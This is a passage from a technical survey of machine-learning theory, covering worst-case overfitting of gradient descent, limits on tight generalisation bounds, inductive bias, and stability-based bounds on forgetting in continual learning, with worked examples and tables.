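| Schliserman and colleagues | GD | 1 | 178nT + 2n² + max{1, 25η²T²} | η ≤ 1/(5√T) | excess risk: min{η√T + 1/(ηT), 1} |
| Livni | GD, T up to order d³ | 4 | d + 1, for any d ≥ 4,096 | any η | excess risk: min{d/n, 1} · min{η√T, 1} |
| Vansover-Hager and colleagues | SGD, two or more passes | 4 | 512n + 1 | any η | excess risk: min{η√T + 1/(ηT), 1} |

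The stability bound for SGD on non-smooth losses contains the same term, η√T. This term is far larger than the true excess risk in the first pass, but from the second pass on it is the correct worst-case rate, as long as T is at most of order n².

These are worst cases, with losses designed to store a dataset in the parameters and read it back. They show that convexity and a Lipschitz constant do not guarantee that a second pass does not cause overfitting, but not that ordinary models overfit this way. Vansover-Hager and colleagues leave open whether this can happen for linear predictors of bounded norm, where uniform convergence keeps the generalisation gap small. Smoothness also makes a large difference, because the stability bound for smooth convex losses has no η√T term.

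Very long training is less well understood. The upper bound for GD also contains a term of order ηT/n, and Livni asks whether GD can still generalise when this term is a constant, for both smooth and non-smooth losses. Amir and colleagues prove that on some problems GD must eventually be stopped if it is to generalise, but their lower bound, of order 1 − 4ⁿ/(ηT), is nontrivial only after exponentially long training.

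### Which algorithms can have tight bounds

A bound might be loose only because nobody has found a better proof, but *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves limits that no better proof can remove. The paper examines when a model's population error can be estimated accurately from the training data, without held-out examples.

Suppose v inputs are equally likely, the model class can label them in every possible way, and a model h fits all n ≤ v/2 training examples. If h is the true labelling, its error is 0. If the true labels of the unseen inputs are unrelated to h, it is wrong on about half of them, so its error is at least about (v − n)/(2v). The training set and the model can be identical in both cases, so any estimate of the error based only on them must be wrong by at least about (v − n)/(4v) in one case, which is at least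 1/8. Gastpar and colleagues prove that such failures occur for a large share of the combinations of algorithm and distribution.

This argument does not apply to stability bounds, because they also use knowledge of the algorithm. But for many algorithms there is a trade-off between learning well and having a tight bound. One example is an algorithm that learns parity functions, which report whether the number of ones among a chosen set of input bits is odd. Two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs. The algorithm favours a family of 2ⁿ parities, closed under addition, and returns a member of it whenever one fits the n training examples. If the true parity belongs to the family, the algorithm often finds it and has an error of 0. If it does not, some member often fits the examples anyway, and its error is 1/2.

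For deterministic algorithms of this kind, with n ≥ 6 and at least n input bits, every estimate of the error can be wrong by at least 0.25 with probability at least 0.32. In a version with 11 possible labels, every estimate can be wrong by about 0.45 with probability above 0.4. Held-out data avoid this problem, since 10,000 test examples estimate an error rate with a standard error of at most 0.005, but they only measure the error and cannot explain why the algorithm worked.

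Gastpar and colleagues conclude that researchers who propose a bound for models with many parameters should state the distributions or algorithms for which it is meant to be tight. They acknowledge that others may not consider tightness across all distributions important.

Parity learning is also unstable, because changing one label can make the algorithm output a different parity function, which changes half of all predictions. *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that certain preferences for some solutions over others make an algorithm unstable and rule out tight bounds, while algorithms whose loss is sufficiently stable do have tight bounds. The paper measures tightness on average over a fixed family of distributions and relates it to the conditional variance of the algorithm's loss. If the same training set could have come from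 distributions on which the learned model has very different losses, no function of the training set can predict the loss well.

### The need for assumptions about the data

Stability limits the generalisation gap but does not ensure a low training loss. The training loss depends on how well the algorithm's inductive bias, its tendency to favour some solutions over others, suits the data. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) argues that a theory of generalisation must justify this bias.

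One example uses the whole numbers from 0 to 18 with arithmetic modulo 19. Suppose an unknown function maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The function x predicts that 0 maps to 0, whereas x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) predicts 9. Both functions fit the data, but most people prefer the first. Each belongs to a class of 361 functions, so class size gives no reason to prefer either. The functions that fit the three observations are divided equally among the 19 possible values at 0. This is a form of the No Free Lunch theorem.

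Experience with earlier problems does not resolve this, because choosing a bias that worked before assumes that the next problem will resemble the earlier ones, and the same counting argument applies to that assumption. Ebtekar and colleagues extend the point to evolution. If the initial population computed functions chosen uniformly at random, survivors of past tests would do no better than chance on a new one.

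Their proposed bias is a version of Solomonoff induction, which averages the predictions of all computer programs and gives more weight to shorter ones. If a program has weight 2^(−b), the average's total logarithmic loss exceeds the program's by at most b bits on any sequence. For b = 1,000 and a million predictions, the difference is at most 0.001 bits per prediction. Program length depends on the programming language, so they give every program access to all the information the learner already has. They then prove that another predictor can do substantially better only if its code contains extra information about the data to be predicted.

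This theorem compares predictors and does not guarantee that any of them has a low loss. The ideal predictor also cannot be computed, and the evidence that neural networks approximate it is preliminary. One cited result is that functions computable by narrow networks occupy a disproportionately large part of the parameter space of wide ones. If training tends to find such functions, this could help explain why networks fit real data more easily than random labels. It is unclear, however, whether the preference extends to all short programs or what it implies for gradient descent.

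## How one changed example carries over into later tasks

The stability bounds so far compare two runs at the end of training on the changed dataset. In continual learning, both runs then train on other tasks, so the loss on task k at the end of the sequence also depends on many steps that use no examples from that task. A small difference between the runs after task k may shrink, persist or grow during these steps.

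### Three parts of forgetting

As before, w⁽ᵏ⁾ and w⁽ᴷ⁾ are the weights after task k and after all K tasks. Adding and subtracting the training loss on task k at both times splits test-time forgetting into three parts:

Rₖ(w⁽ᴷ⁾) − Rₖ(w⁽ᵏ⁾) = [Rₖ(w⁽ᴷ⁾) − R̂ₖ(w⁽ᴷ⁾)] + [R̂ₖ(w⁽ᴷ⁾) − R̂ₖ(w⁽ᵏ⁾)] + [R̂ₖ(w⁽ᵏ⁾) − Rₖ(w⁽ᵏ⁾)].

The first bracket is the delayed generalisation gap, the second is train-time forgetting, and the third is the negative of the generalisation gap just after task k. Taheri et al. and Zheng et al. both start from this identity.

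In the digit example, the expected loss on fresh images of 0s and 1s rose from 0.05 to 0.40. If the loss on the training images rose from 0.02 to 0.30, the three brackets are 0.10, 0.28 and −0.03, which add up to the test-time forgetting of 0.35.

The third bracket often adds little to forgetting. For a nonnegative loss it is at most R̂ₖ(w⁽ᵏ⁾), which is small if the model fits task k well by the end of that task. Taheri and colleagues drop it for this reason. A large generalisation gap just after task k even reduces forgetting, since a model that already does badly on fresh examples has less performance to lose.

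Stability bounds the two generalisation gaps. Train-time forgetting is the difference between two losses on the same training examples, so bounding it requires a separate argument about optimisation.

### Why the changed example must belong to task k

The swapping proof exchanges a training example with a fresh one, which leaves all expectations unchanged only if both come from the same distribution. The pooled examples of all K tasks do not share a distribution, so exchanging an image of a 0 from the first task with an image of a 2 from the second would change the expected losses, and the proof would fail. To bound the gap on task k, we must therefore replace an example from task k with another from the same task.

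The examples of other tasks also affect the final weights, but sensitivity to them does not create a gap on task k. For example, if training on 2s and 3s removes every effect of the first task, the final weights are independent of the training images of 0s and 1s. The expected delayed gap on the first task is then zero, even if the weights are extremely sensitive to a single image of a 2.

We can therefore hold the data of all other tasks fixed and treat the whole training sequence as one algorithm whose only input is the training set of task k. As Taheri and colleagues note about their own bound, the result holds for any training sets of the later tasks and is an average only over the data of task k. The high-probability bounds for uniformly stable algorithms also apply to this combined algorithm. But the sample size in these bounds is n, not Kn, so data from other tasks do not tighten them.

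Zheng and colleagues define two stability constants for task k. Both are worst cases over the datasets of all tasks, the example replaced in task k, and the test point z.

- Within-task stability, ε_within, is the largest change in the expected loss f(w⁽ᵏ⁾; z), measured just after task k.
- Cross-task stability, ε_cross, is the largest change in the expected loss f(w⁽ᴷ⁾; z), measured after all K tasks.

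To adapt the swapping proof, draw a second set of examples from the distribution of task k, keep the data of the other tasks fixed, and let A(S) be the weights at the time of measurement. The same exchange of names then shows that

|E[Rₖ(w⁽ᵏ⁾) − R̂ₖ(w⁽ᵏ⁾)]| ≤ ε_within and |E[Rₖ(w⁽ᴷ⁾) − R̂ₖ(w⁽ᴷ⁾)]| ≤ ε_cross.

Expected test-time forgetting is therefore at most ε_cross + ε_within plus the expected train-time forgetting. Taheri and colleagues use a leave-one-out version, which deletes one example from task k and leaves the other tasks unchanged.

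### Convex losses

Suppose that the loss on every example of every task is convex, L-Lipschitz and β-smooth, and that no step size exceeds 2/β. Suppose also that SGD is run with the same random draws on two sequences of datasets that differ in one example of task k.

1. Before task k, the data are identical, so the runs are identical too.
2. During task k, the single-task argument applies, so the expected distance between the runs is at most 2ηLT/n at the end of the task.
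3. In later tasks, both runs use the same example at every step. These steps are non-expansive, so the distance never grows again.

Multiplying by L gives the theorem of Zheng and colleagues for a constant step size:

ε_cross ≤ 2ηL²T/n.

This equals the bound on ε_within, however many tasks follow. With L = 1, η = 0.01 and n = T = 10,000, the bound is 0.02. It does not depend on the step sizes or lengths of the later tasks, or on how similar the tasks are. The same argument applies to full-batch GD.

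The bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. In the earlier example with losses Lw and −Lw, two runs of full-batch GD are exactly 2ηLT/n apart after one task. If every later task has a linear loss, both runs move by the same amount at each step, so the distance between them doesn't change.

If every loss is γ-strongly convex and η ≤ 1/β, each later task brings the runs closer together, multiplying the distance between them by at most (1 − ηγ)ᵀ. But the delayed gap can shrink even as the model gets worse at task k. Suppose each example z is a number and the loss is (w − z)²/2, where the single parameter w starts at zero. The examples have variance 1 in both tasks, with mean 0 in the first and mean 1 in the second. With n = 100, η = 0.01 and T = 1,000, full-batch GD ends each task almost exactly at the average of that task's examples. The expected gap on the first task falls from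 0.01 just after that task to about 0.0000004 after the second, while the population risk on the first task rises by 0.5. The gap shrinks because the final weight hardly depends on the first dataset.

A common remedy for forgetting adds a penalty (λ/2)‖w − w⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾‖² during task j, which pulls the weights towards those that the previous task left. In the later tasks, the two runs have different weights to return to, so their penalties differ as well. If d₀ is the distance between the runs at the start of such a task and η ≤ 2/(β + 2λ), then

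dₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − ηλ)dₜ + ηλd₀.

The distance therefore never exceeds d₀, and the bound on ε_cross still holds.

Replay, which mixes stored examples of old tasks into the new data, weakens the bound because SGD can draw the changed example again in later tasks. If a share r of the later draws comes from task k's training set, SGD draws the changed example with probability r/n at each later step, and each later task adds 2rηL²T/n to the bound. With r = 10% and nine later tasks, the bound is 1.9 times as large as without replay. Replay may still reduce forgetting overall because it also helps keep the training loss on task k low.

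The no-growth result also depends on smoothness. If the losses have corners, a shared step can increase the squared distance by as much as 4η²L², and K − k later tasks can increase it by as much as 4η²L²T(K − k). For full-batch GD with the values above, the bound on the distance rises from 2.04 just after task k to about 6.3 after nine more tasks.

### How later tasks amplify a difference

Without convexity, a shared step of size η can multiply the distance by as much as 1 + ηβ, which is at most e^(ηβ). Let s be the sum of all step sizes used after task k. The later tasks together then multiply the distance by at most

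a = e^(βs).

With a constant step size η, s = ηT(K − k). If η = 0.01, β = 1 and T = 1,000, each later task can multiply the distance by about 21,000. Zheng and colleagues therefore give non-convex stability bounds only for shrinking step sizes, and compare two schedules.

In the first, the step size restarts at each task, so that step t of every task has size c/t. The step sizes in one task add up to at most c(1 + ln T), and hence

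a ≤ (eT)^(cβ(K−k)).

In the second, the step size keeps decaying across tasks, so that step t of task j has size c/((j − 1)T + t). For j ≥ 2, these add up to at most c ln(j/(j − 1)), and task j multiplies the distance by at most (j/(j − 1))^(cβ). In the product over tasks k + 1 to K, all the intermediate numbers cancel:

a ≤ (K/k)^(cβ).

With T = 1,000, cβ = 0.1, K = 10 and k = 1, the factor is about 1,233 if the step sizes restart with each task and 1.26 if they keep decaying across tasks. The approximations account for little of this difference, since multiplying the exact factors 1 + cβ/t for restarted steps still gives about 785.

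### From amplification to a bound on the gap

The rest of the proof uses the first-draw argument of Hardt and colleagues, applied to the steps of task k. Suppose that losses lie between 0 and 1, write q = cβ, and let t₀ be the cut-off time within task k. With restarted steps,

ε_cross ≤ t₀/n + (2aL²/(βn))[(T/t₀)^q − 1].

Amplification makes an early difference more costly, so the best cut-off moves later, to t₀ = (2acL²)^(1/(q+1)) T^(q/(q+1)). If this is less than T, the bound becomes

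ε_cross ≤ (1 + 1/q)(2acL²)^(1/(q+1)) T^(q/(q+1))/n − 2aL²/(βn).

Setting a = 1 gives the bound on ε_within, which is slightly smaller than the single-task theorem above because it keeps the subtracted term.

If the best cut-off is T or more, the bound is T/n. SGD draws the changed example during task k with probability at most T/n, and otherwise the two runs stay identical. Since losses differ by at most 1, ε_cross is at most T/n, whatever happens in later tasks. With 1,000 steps per task and 10,000 examples, this limit is 0.1. It does not apply to full-batch GD. In the earlier ridge example from *Stability and Generalization of Learning Algorithms that Converge to Global Optima*, changing one training point changes full-batch GD's loss by at least 1/2 within a single task.

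With continuing decay, the first task has the same formula as above, with a = K^q. For k > 1, the steps are already small when task k begins, so the proof does not need a cut-off. A difference created at step t of task k is at most 2cL/n divided by (k − 1)T + t, and later steps multiply it by at most (KT/((k − 1)T + t))^q. Adding up these contributions gives

ε_cross ≤ (2L²/(βn))[(K/(k − 1))^q − (K/k)^q].

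This bound does not contain T. The table shows both schedules for n = 10,000, T = 1,000, K = 10, L = β = 1 and c = 0.1.

| Task k | Amplification, restarted | Bound on ε_cross, restarted | Amplification, continuing | Bound on ε_cross, continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,233 | 0.061 | 1.26 | 0.00034 |
| 5 | 52 | 0.0069 | 1.07 | 0.0000048 |
| 9 | 2.2 | 0.00054 | 1.01 | 0.0000024 |

The bound on ε_within for the first task is 0.00028 under both schedules. Training on nine later tasks therefore raises the bound for that task about 220-fold if the step sizes restart, but only by about a fifth if they keep decaying. Restarting also affects early tasks far more than late ones, because more training follows the early tasks.

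Growth of this size can occur. In the earlier one-parameter case, the changed example pushes two runs of SGD to opposite sides of a ridge. If every example of every later task has the same ridge-shaped loss, then with restarted steps of size 0.1/t and shuffled data, the change in expected loss is about 0.0002 after the first task and 0.043 after all ten. The upper bound is 0.061. This case is artificial, because every later task must have its ridge exactly between the two runs, but it rules out a much smaller bound that uses only L, β and the step sizes.

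### How long each task may last

Zheng and colleagues also ask how quickly T may grow with n if the bound is to tend to zero, with c, β, L, K and k fixed. For the gap just after the first task, or after any task with restarted steps, T must grow more slowly than n^((1+q)/q). For the delayed gap with restarted steps, the bound is of order T^(q(K−k+1)/(q+1))/n, so the condition becomes

T grows more slowly than n^((1+q)/(q(K−k+1))).

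With q = 0.1, the exponent is 11 for a single task, but only 1.1 if nine more tasks follow. If q(K − k) exceeds 1, the exponent falls below 1. The T/n bound is then tighter, and it goes to zero if T grows more slowly than n. Later tasks thus reduce the permitted training time from many passes over the data to roughly one pass per task.

With continuing decay, the exponent for the first task is (1 + q)/q, as in the single-task case. For every later task, the bound is of order 1/n for all T, so it does not limit training time.

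Continuing the decay also limits how much the model can learn. After the first task in the example, it allows the weights to move at most 0.23 during the remaining nine tasks combined, however long each task lasts. With restarted steps they can move up to about 7.1. The same trade-off applies to any step-size schedule. If the later tasks must move the weights a distance r, their step sizes must add up to at least r/L, so the factor e^(βs) is at least e^(βr/L). For L = β = 1, keeping the factor below 2 limits the total movement after task k to about 0.69.

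### Why the factors are pessimistic

The constant β bounds the curvature of the loss for all weights, examples and directions. The amplification factors assume that, at every later step, the curvature is −β in the direction in which the two runs differ. If the curvature in that direction is positive, a small step brings the runs closer together. For a single task, Kuzborskij and Lampert replaced β with a quantity based on the curvature near the starting point. An analogous bound for later tasks would use the curvature of their losses near w⁽ᵏ⁾, where training on them begins.

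The factors also don't depend on how well the model fits the later tasks. They are the same whether the training loss on the next task stays near 2 or drops to 0.001 within a few steps. But in a wide network with a self-bounded loss, the possible expansion shrinks as that training loss falls.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested how two training runs separate under almost the same conditions as in the tasks after task k. They copied a partly trained network, slightly perturbed the weights of one copy, and trained both copies on identical data with identical random choices. Some perturbations were single gradient steps on a random batch, rescaled to a chosen size, much like the effect of a changed example. The models included image classifiers and the language models BERT and OLMo.

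The distance between the copies did not grow exponentially during training. In a randomly initialised network, changing a single weight early in training was enough to make the copies end up in different low-loss regions, but this sensitivity fell quickly as training went on. Pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable, which is encouraging for continual learning, where every task after the first starts from trained weights. However, the experiments used typical perturbations on ordinary data, so the results do not bound ε_cross. Stability also varied greatly between fine-tuning tasks, and in some cases more pre-training made a language model less stable.

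## How the training loss of later tasks enters the bound

The factor e^(βs) is far too large for a wide two-layer network, whose loss has little negative curvature. Taheri and colleagues use the small negative curvature to bound the delayed generalisation gap in their ICML 2026 paper. Theorem 2.3 covers Lipschitz, smooth losses, and its bound grows with the number of later steps. Theorem B.1, in the appendix, requires a self-bounded loss and replaces that number with the cumulative training loss of the later tasks.

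### Deleting one example from task k

The model is the two-layer network of width m from before, with inputs of length at most 1 and an activation whose first two derivatives are at most 1 in absolute value. Full-batch GD trains the hidden weights with a constant step size η, small enough for the earlier bound on how much a step expands distances to hold. The loss is φ(yΦ(w, x)), where φ is smooth and has slope at most 1.

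As before, compare a run on all the data with a run that lacks example i of task k but still divides by n.

1. Before task k, the two runs are identical.
2. At each step of task k, the n − 1 shared examples multiply the distance between the runs by at most 1 + η/√m, and the deleted example adds at most η/n. After T steps the distance is therefore at most (ηT/n) e^(ηT/√m).
3. In the K − k later tasks, both runs have the same training loss. Each step multiplies the distance by at most 1 + η/√m, and all of these steps together by at most e^(ηT(K−k)/√m).
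4. The loss is 1-Lipschitz in the weights, so the expected gap is at most twice the average distance over i.

The result is

E[Rₖ(w⁽ᴷ⁾) − R̂ₖ(w⁽ᴷ⁾)] ≤ (2ηT/n) exp(ηT(K − k + 1)/√m).

Theorem 2.3 states this up to a constant factor. Taheri and colleagues also present this form in their conference slides, where they add it to train-time forgetting to bound test-time forgetting.

The table gives the bound with all constants set to 1, for ηT = 100, n = 500 and K = 5.

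| Width m | Task 1 | Task 3 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 | 4.0 | 0.54 |
| 250,000 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| 6.25 × 10¹⁰ | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The width in the last row comes from the slides' conditions for learning K tasks without forgetting. Ignoring constants and logarithms, these conditions are n = d²K, ηT = d² and m = d⁸K⁴, where d is the input dimension. The table uses d = 10. The delayed gap alone requires far less width, because the exponential factor is at most e once √m reaches ηT(K − k + 1), which for the first task takes 250,000 neurons.

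Even at m = 10,000, the factor here is e⁴, or about 55, which is far smaller than the e^(βs) from the general argument. The logistic loss of this network has β of about 0.26, and the step sizes in the four tasks after the first add up to 400, so e^(βs) would be e¹⁰⁴. The factor here is smaller because positive curvature, which accounts for most of β, does not increase the distance between the runs when the step size is small enough.

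The proof also works if the step size varies, with ηT replaced by the sum of the step sizes in a task, although Zheng and colleagues list the constant step size among the restrictions of the main theorems in this work. With step size 1/t, t restarting at 1 in every task, and T = 1,000, the sum is about 7.5, and the bound for the first task at m = 10,000 falls from 30 to 0.022. The drawback, as before, is that the weights can move less, at most 7.5 per task instead of 100.

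### The part that width cannot remove

As m grows, the bound tends to a constant times ηT/n, the same order as the bound for convex losses. A simple case shows that this limit has the right order.

Suppose the network is so wide that it is exactly linear in its weights, and let the loss be 1 − yΦ(w, x). Write g = y∇Φ(w₀, x) for one example of task k, ḡ for the average of g over the n training examples, and μ for its expected value. During task k, GD moves the weights by exactly ηTḡ. All other movement, before and after, is independent of the examples of task k. On these examples the training loss depends on the weights only through ⟨w, ḡ⟩ and the population risk only through ⟨w, μ⟩, and so

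E[Rₖ(w⁽ᴷ⁾) − R̂ₖ(w⁽ᴷ⁾)] = ηT E⟨ḡ, ḡ − μ⟩ = ηT E‖ḡ − μ‖² = ηTV/n,

where V is the total variance of g and is at most 1. The later tasks leave the gap exactly as it was at the end of task k. With ηT = 100 and n = 500, it is 0.2V, however many tasks follow. For this loss, only more examples or less training on task k can reduce the gap.

### When the difference really grows

The exponential factor is not merely an artefact of the proof. Keep the loss 1 − yΦ, but let the network have finite width and the activation σ(u) = u²/2. A GD step then changes the weights of neuron j to

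wⱼ + (η/√m) aⱼ A wⱼ,

where A is the average of y x xᵀ over the current training set. This map is linear, so the difference between two runs obeys the same equation.

Suppose that in every later task half the examples are a unit vector v with label +1, and the other half are a perpendicular unit vector with label −1. The part of the difference along v then grows by a factor of exactly 1 + η/(2√m) per step in each neuron with aⱼ = +1. For the first task in the example above, with m = 10,000, the four later tasks multiply this part by about e², or 7.4, while the bound allows a factor of 55.

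Growth should be much weaker on the tasks that Taheri and colleagues study. In their data, each class consists of two Gaussian clusters with opposite centres of length 1/√d. With many examples, the largest eigenvalue of A is close to 1/(2d), or 0.05 for d = 10, whereas the bound assumes 1. The centres of different tasks are also perpendicular. Deleting an example of task k mainly changes the weights along that task's centres, and in those directions the matrix A of a later task is close to zero.

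The linear loss also exaggerates the growth because its slope stays at −1 however well the network fits an example. A task that the network has already learned therefore keeps pushing the runs apart. The slope of the logistic loss tends to zero as the fit improves.

### The exponent for a self-bounded loss

Let Cⱼ be the cumulative training loss during task j, and let Q = Cₖ₊₁ + … + C_K be the total for the tasks after task k. As before, if the loss is self-bounded, a step on task j multiplies the distance between the two runs by at most 1 + (η/√m) max R̂ⱼ, where the maximum is over the line segment between their current parameters.

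If the loss on the segment is comparable to the loss of the run on all the data, the later steps together multiply the distance by at most exp(c₀ηQ/√m) for some constant c₀. Theorem B.1 combines this factor with the single-task stability bound for task k. Up to a constant factor, it states

E[Rₖ(w⁽ᴷ⁾) − R̂ₖ(w⁽ᴷ⁾)] ≤ (η/n) E[ exp(c₀ηQ/√m) Cₖ ].

The theorem places two conditions on the width m. First, √m must be at least of order ηQ. Second, as in the single-task theorem of Taheri and Thrampoulidis, task k must be learnable without moving the weights far. There must be weights w*ₖ at a distance D from the start of task k such that D² is at least ηT R̂ₖ(w*ₖ) and at least η times the training loss at the start. The width m must then be at least of order D⁴.

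The exponent depends strongly on how well the network fits the later tasks. The table uses c₀ = 1 and five later tasks with T = 4,000 and η = 0.1.

| Loss at step t of each later task | ηQ | Exponent at m = 10,000 | Factor | Width at which the exponent is 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 throughout | 2,000 | 20 | 490 million | 64 million |
| 0.325 throughout | 650 | 6.5 | 665 | 6.8 million |
| 1/√t | 63 | 0.63 | 1.9 | 62,500 |
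| 1/t | 4.4 | 0.044 | 1.05 | 315 |

In the first row, the later tasks contribute as much as they do in Theorem 2.3, where every step counts fully. The value 0.325 in the second row is the lowest possible average logistic loss when 10% of the labels are wrong at random and the network cannot memorise them. Label noise in a later task can therefore weaken the guarantee for an earlier task whose labels are all correct.

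The theorem requires √m to be at least of order ηQ, which keeps the exponent at most a constant. The large factors in the first two rows therefore do not appear in any bound it proves. The later tasks determine how wide the network must be, and the bound is of order ηCₖ/n, the same as for a single task. Theorem 2.3 has no minimum width, so it still applies to narrower networks.

The leading factor improves too. If the loss on task k also falls as 1/t, Cₖ is about 8.9. With n = 500, the leading factor ηCₖ/n is 0.0018, compared with 0.8 for the factor ηT/n in Theorem 2.3.

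A width of 10,000 easily meets the first condition in the last row of the table, but not necessarily the second. Suppose task k is the first task and the untrained network outputs zero on every input. Weights at distance D can produce outputs of size at most D, so their logistic loss is at least log(1 + e^(−D)). With ηT = 400, the requirement D² ≥ ηT R̂ₖ(w*ₖ) then implies that D is at least 3.48. Taheri and Thrampoulidis require m ≥ 4,096D⁴, which is at least about 600,000 neurons. In this example, task k requires a much larger width than the five later tasks do.

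### The missing step about the second run

The expansion factor depends on the largest loss on the segment between the two runs, but Q contains the loss of only one of them. The earlier lemma bounds the largest loss on the segment by a constant times the larger of the losses at its ends, so the loss of the run without example i also enters the proof. Lemma B.5 in the appendix therefore requires √m to be at least of order η times the later losses of both runs combined, while the condition in Theorem B.1 involves only the run on all the data.

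To get from one condition to the other, the proof assumes that the two runs have losses of the same order on the later tasks. The ICML version still marks this assumption "needs proof". The appendix justifies it by noting that removing one example does not affect the bounds on the training loss, but two runs can satisfy the same upper bound and still have very different losses. Both runs also train on the full datasets of the later tasks, so they differ in where they start those tasks, not in how many examples they have.

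Let dᵢ be the distance between the runs at the end of task k. When dᵢ is small, self-boundedness provides the missing step.

1. A self-bounded loss satisfies ‖∇R̂ⱼ(w)‖ ≤ R̂ⱼ(w), so the logarithm of R̂ⱼ changes by at most the distance moved. If the two runs are at most 1 apart, the loss anywhere on the segment between them is at most e times the loss of the run on all the data.
2. As long as this holds, a later step on task j multiplies the distance by at most 1 + (eη/√m) R̂ⱼ, with R̂ⱼ evaluated in the run on all the data.
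3. If √m ≥ 4ηQ, all these factors multiply to at most exp(eηQ/√m) ≤ e^(e/4), which is less than 2. If dᵢ is at most 1/2, the distance therefore never exceeds 1, and the first step remains valid throughout.

The second run's loss no longer appears, so a condition on one run is enough. The factor is also the same for every i, which makes it easy to average over the deleted example. With the single-task bound from before, the result is

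E[Rₖ(w⁽ᴷ⁾) − R̂ₖ(w⁽ᴷ⁾)] ≤ (4η/n) E[ exp(eηQ/√m) Cₖ ].

The extra requirement dᵢ ≤ 1/2 is usually mild. Under the width condition for task k, dᵢ is at most 2η/n times the cumulative loss on example i, so the requirement holds if n is at least 4η times this loss. With η = 0.1 and a cumulative loss of 9 on every example, four training examples are enough. Even if the network never learns example i, the gradient of the loss on that example has length at most 1, so n ≥ 4ηT suffices. With the same η and T = 4,000, that is 1,600 examples. With longer training on a smaller dataset that contains such an example, the two runs may be too far apart for this argument, and the assumption about the second run remains unproved.

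### A quantity known only after training

Q is known only after the later tasks have finished, so Theorem B.1 cannot guide the choice of width in advance without a separate bound on Q. Theorem 2.3 can, because it needs only η, T, K, n and m.

Measuring Q in one completed run is not enough either, because the theorem averages over the training set of task k. With a different training set, the later tasks start from different weights and have different losses, even though their own data are the same. Q is therefore random and belongs inside the expectation, together with Cₖ. An earlier version of the appendix puts the exponential outside, as if Q were fixed. This is harmless only if the same bound on Q holds for almost every training set of task k, and the width condition must hold for almost every such set anyway.

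A bound on Q in advance is possible if every later task is easy to learn from the weights at which it starts. Taheri and Thrampoulidis place no restriction on the starting point in their single-task bound on the training loss, so it also applies to later tasks. Suppose that weights with a training loss of at most 1/T on task j lie at a distance Dⱼ from the start of that task, and that Dⱼ² is at least η and at least η times the starting loss. For a small enough step size and m ≥ 324Dⱼ⁴, their theorem implies

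ηCⱼ ≤ 2η + 3.5Dⱼ².

The right-hand side depends on T only through Dⱼ, which often grows logarithmically. In that case, longer training on the later tasks hardly changes the exponent, unlike in Theorem 2.3.

The relation between tasks enters the bound through the distance Dⱼ. On data that the network's features separate with margin γ, the earlier formula gives Dⱼ = (2b + log T)/γ, where b now bounds the size of the outputs at the start of task j. With γ = 0.5, T = 4,000 and b = 0, this distance is 16.6. Five such tasks give ηQ ≤ 4,800, so the condition √m ≥ 4ηQ requires about 370 million neurons. Suppose instead that a later task uses the previous task's images with the two labels swapped. The network's outputs at the start of this task are then large and wrong, say with b = log T. The distance triples, the bound on ηCⱼ rises about ninefold, and the width needed for a sequence of such tasks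 rises about 81-fold.

These widths are upper bounds from a chain of inequalities, and the measured cumulative loss may be far smaller. The dependence on the starting loss is still plausible, because a task that contradicts the previous one starts with a high training loss. During those first steps, the network has the most negative curvature and the two runs can separate fastest.

Zheng and colleagues avoid all of these difficulties, because their stability bounds contain no training loss and assume no particular architecture.

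### The activation and the loss

Taheri and Thrampoulidis assume an activation with bounded slope, while the continual-learning paper studies networks with a quadratic activation, whose slope is unbounded. They call the assumption mild because one can restrict the weights to a bounded region, but plain GD does not do this.

The problem is smaller when the network is wide. For σ(u) = u²/2, the second derivative is constant, so the bound on the negative curvature is unaffected. The length of ∇Φ(w, x) differs from its value at w₀ by at most ‖w − w₀‖/√m. If it is at most 1 at w₀, it stays below 2 while the weights are within √m of w₀. With ηT = 100 and K = 5, the weights can then move at most 1,000 over the whole sequence, so a million neurons are enough for the bounds to hold, with larger constants and a smaller limit on the step size. This argument fails at m = 10,000, so the value of 30 in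 the first table is not a proved bound for a quadratic network.

The choice of loss causes a more serious mismatch. Taheri and colleagues analyse train-time forgetting with the hinge loss max{0, 1 − yΦ(w, x)}. At a loss of 0.01 its slope still has size 1, so it is not self-bounded, and Theorem B.1 does not apply. The hinge loss also has a corner, which Theorem 2.3 excludes. The training analysis avoids the corner by keeping every output in the region where the loss equals 1 − yΦ(w, x), which is smooth and 1-Lipschitz. Theorem 2.3 can then bound the delayed gap if the run with one example deleted also stays in that region.

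With the logistic loss, the position is reversed. For the first task of the clustered data, Taheri and colleagues show that the training loss after t steps is of order d²(log t)²/t. If the network is wide enough for both conditions of Theorem B.1, the delayed gap is of order

d²(log T)³/n,

compared with at least ηT/n in Theorem 2.3. The improvement appears only for long runs. With constants set to 1, d = 10 and η = 1, the new bound is the smaller of the two only after about 176,000 steps per task. The paper has no bound on train-time forgetting for the logistic loss to go with it, and so the guarantee for test-time forgetting rests on Theorem 2.3.

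## From the generalisation gap to forgetting

Train-time forgetting, the part of test-time forgetting that stability does not bound, can be large even when the generalisation gaps are tiny. This happened in the earlier example with one weight and two tasks, where the loss on the first task rose by 0.5. Two papers bound train-time forgetting. Zheng and colleagues relate it to the angle between the gradients of different tasks, for any Lipschitz, smooth loss. Taheri and colleagues calculate it for one family of tasks.

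### How a step on one task changes the loss on another

Suppose SGD takes a step of size η on an example from a later task j, and let g be the gradient on that example.

1. The training loss on task k is β-smooth, so R̂ₖ(w − ηg) ≤ R̂ₖ(w) − η⟨∇R̂ₖ(w), g⟩ + (β/2)η²‖g‖².
2. SGD draws the example uniformly, so g equals ∇R̂ⱼ(w) on average. Its length is at most L.
3. Adding up all the steps after task k gives the bound of Zheng and colleagues:

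expected train-time forgetting ≤ −G + (βL²/2) × (the sum of the squared step sizes after task k).

Here G, the cumulative gradient alignment, is the sum of ηE⟨∇R̂ₖ(w), ∇R̂ⱼ(w)⟩ over those steps, where j is the task in training at each step. It is positive if, on balance, the steps that reduce the loss on later tasks also reduce the loss on task k. The proof does not require convexity.

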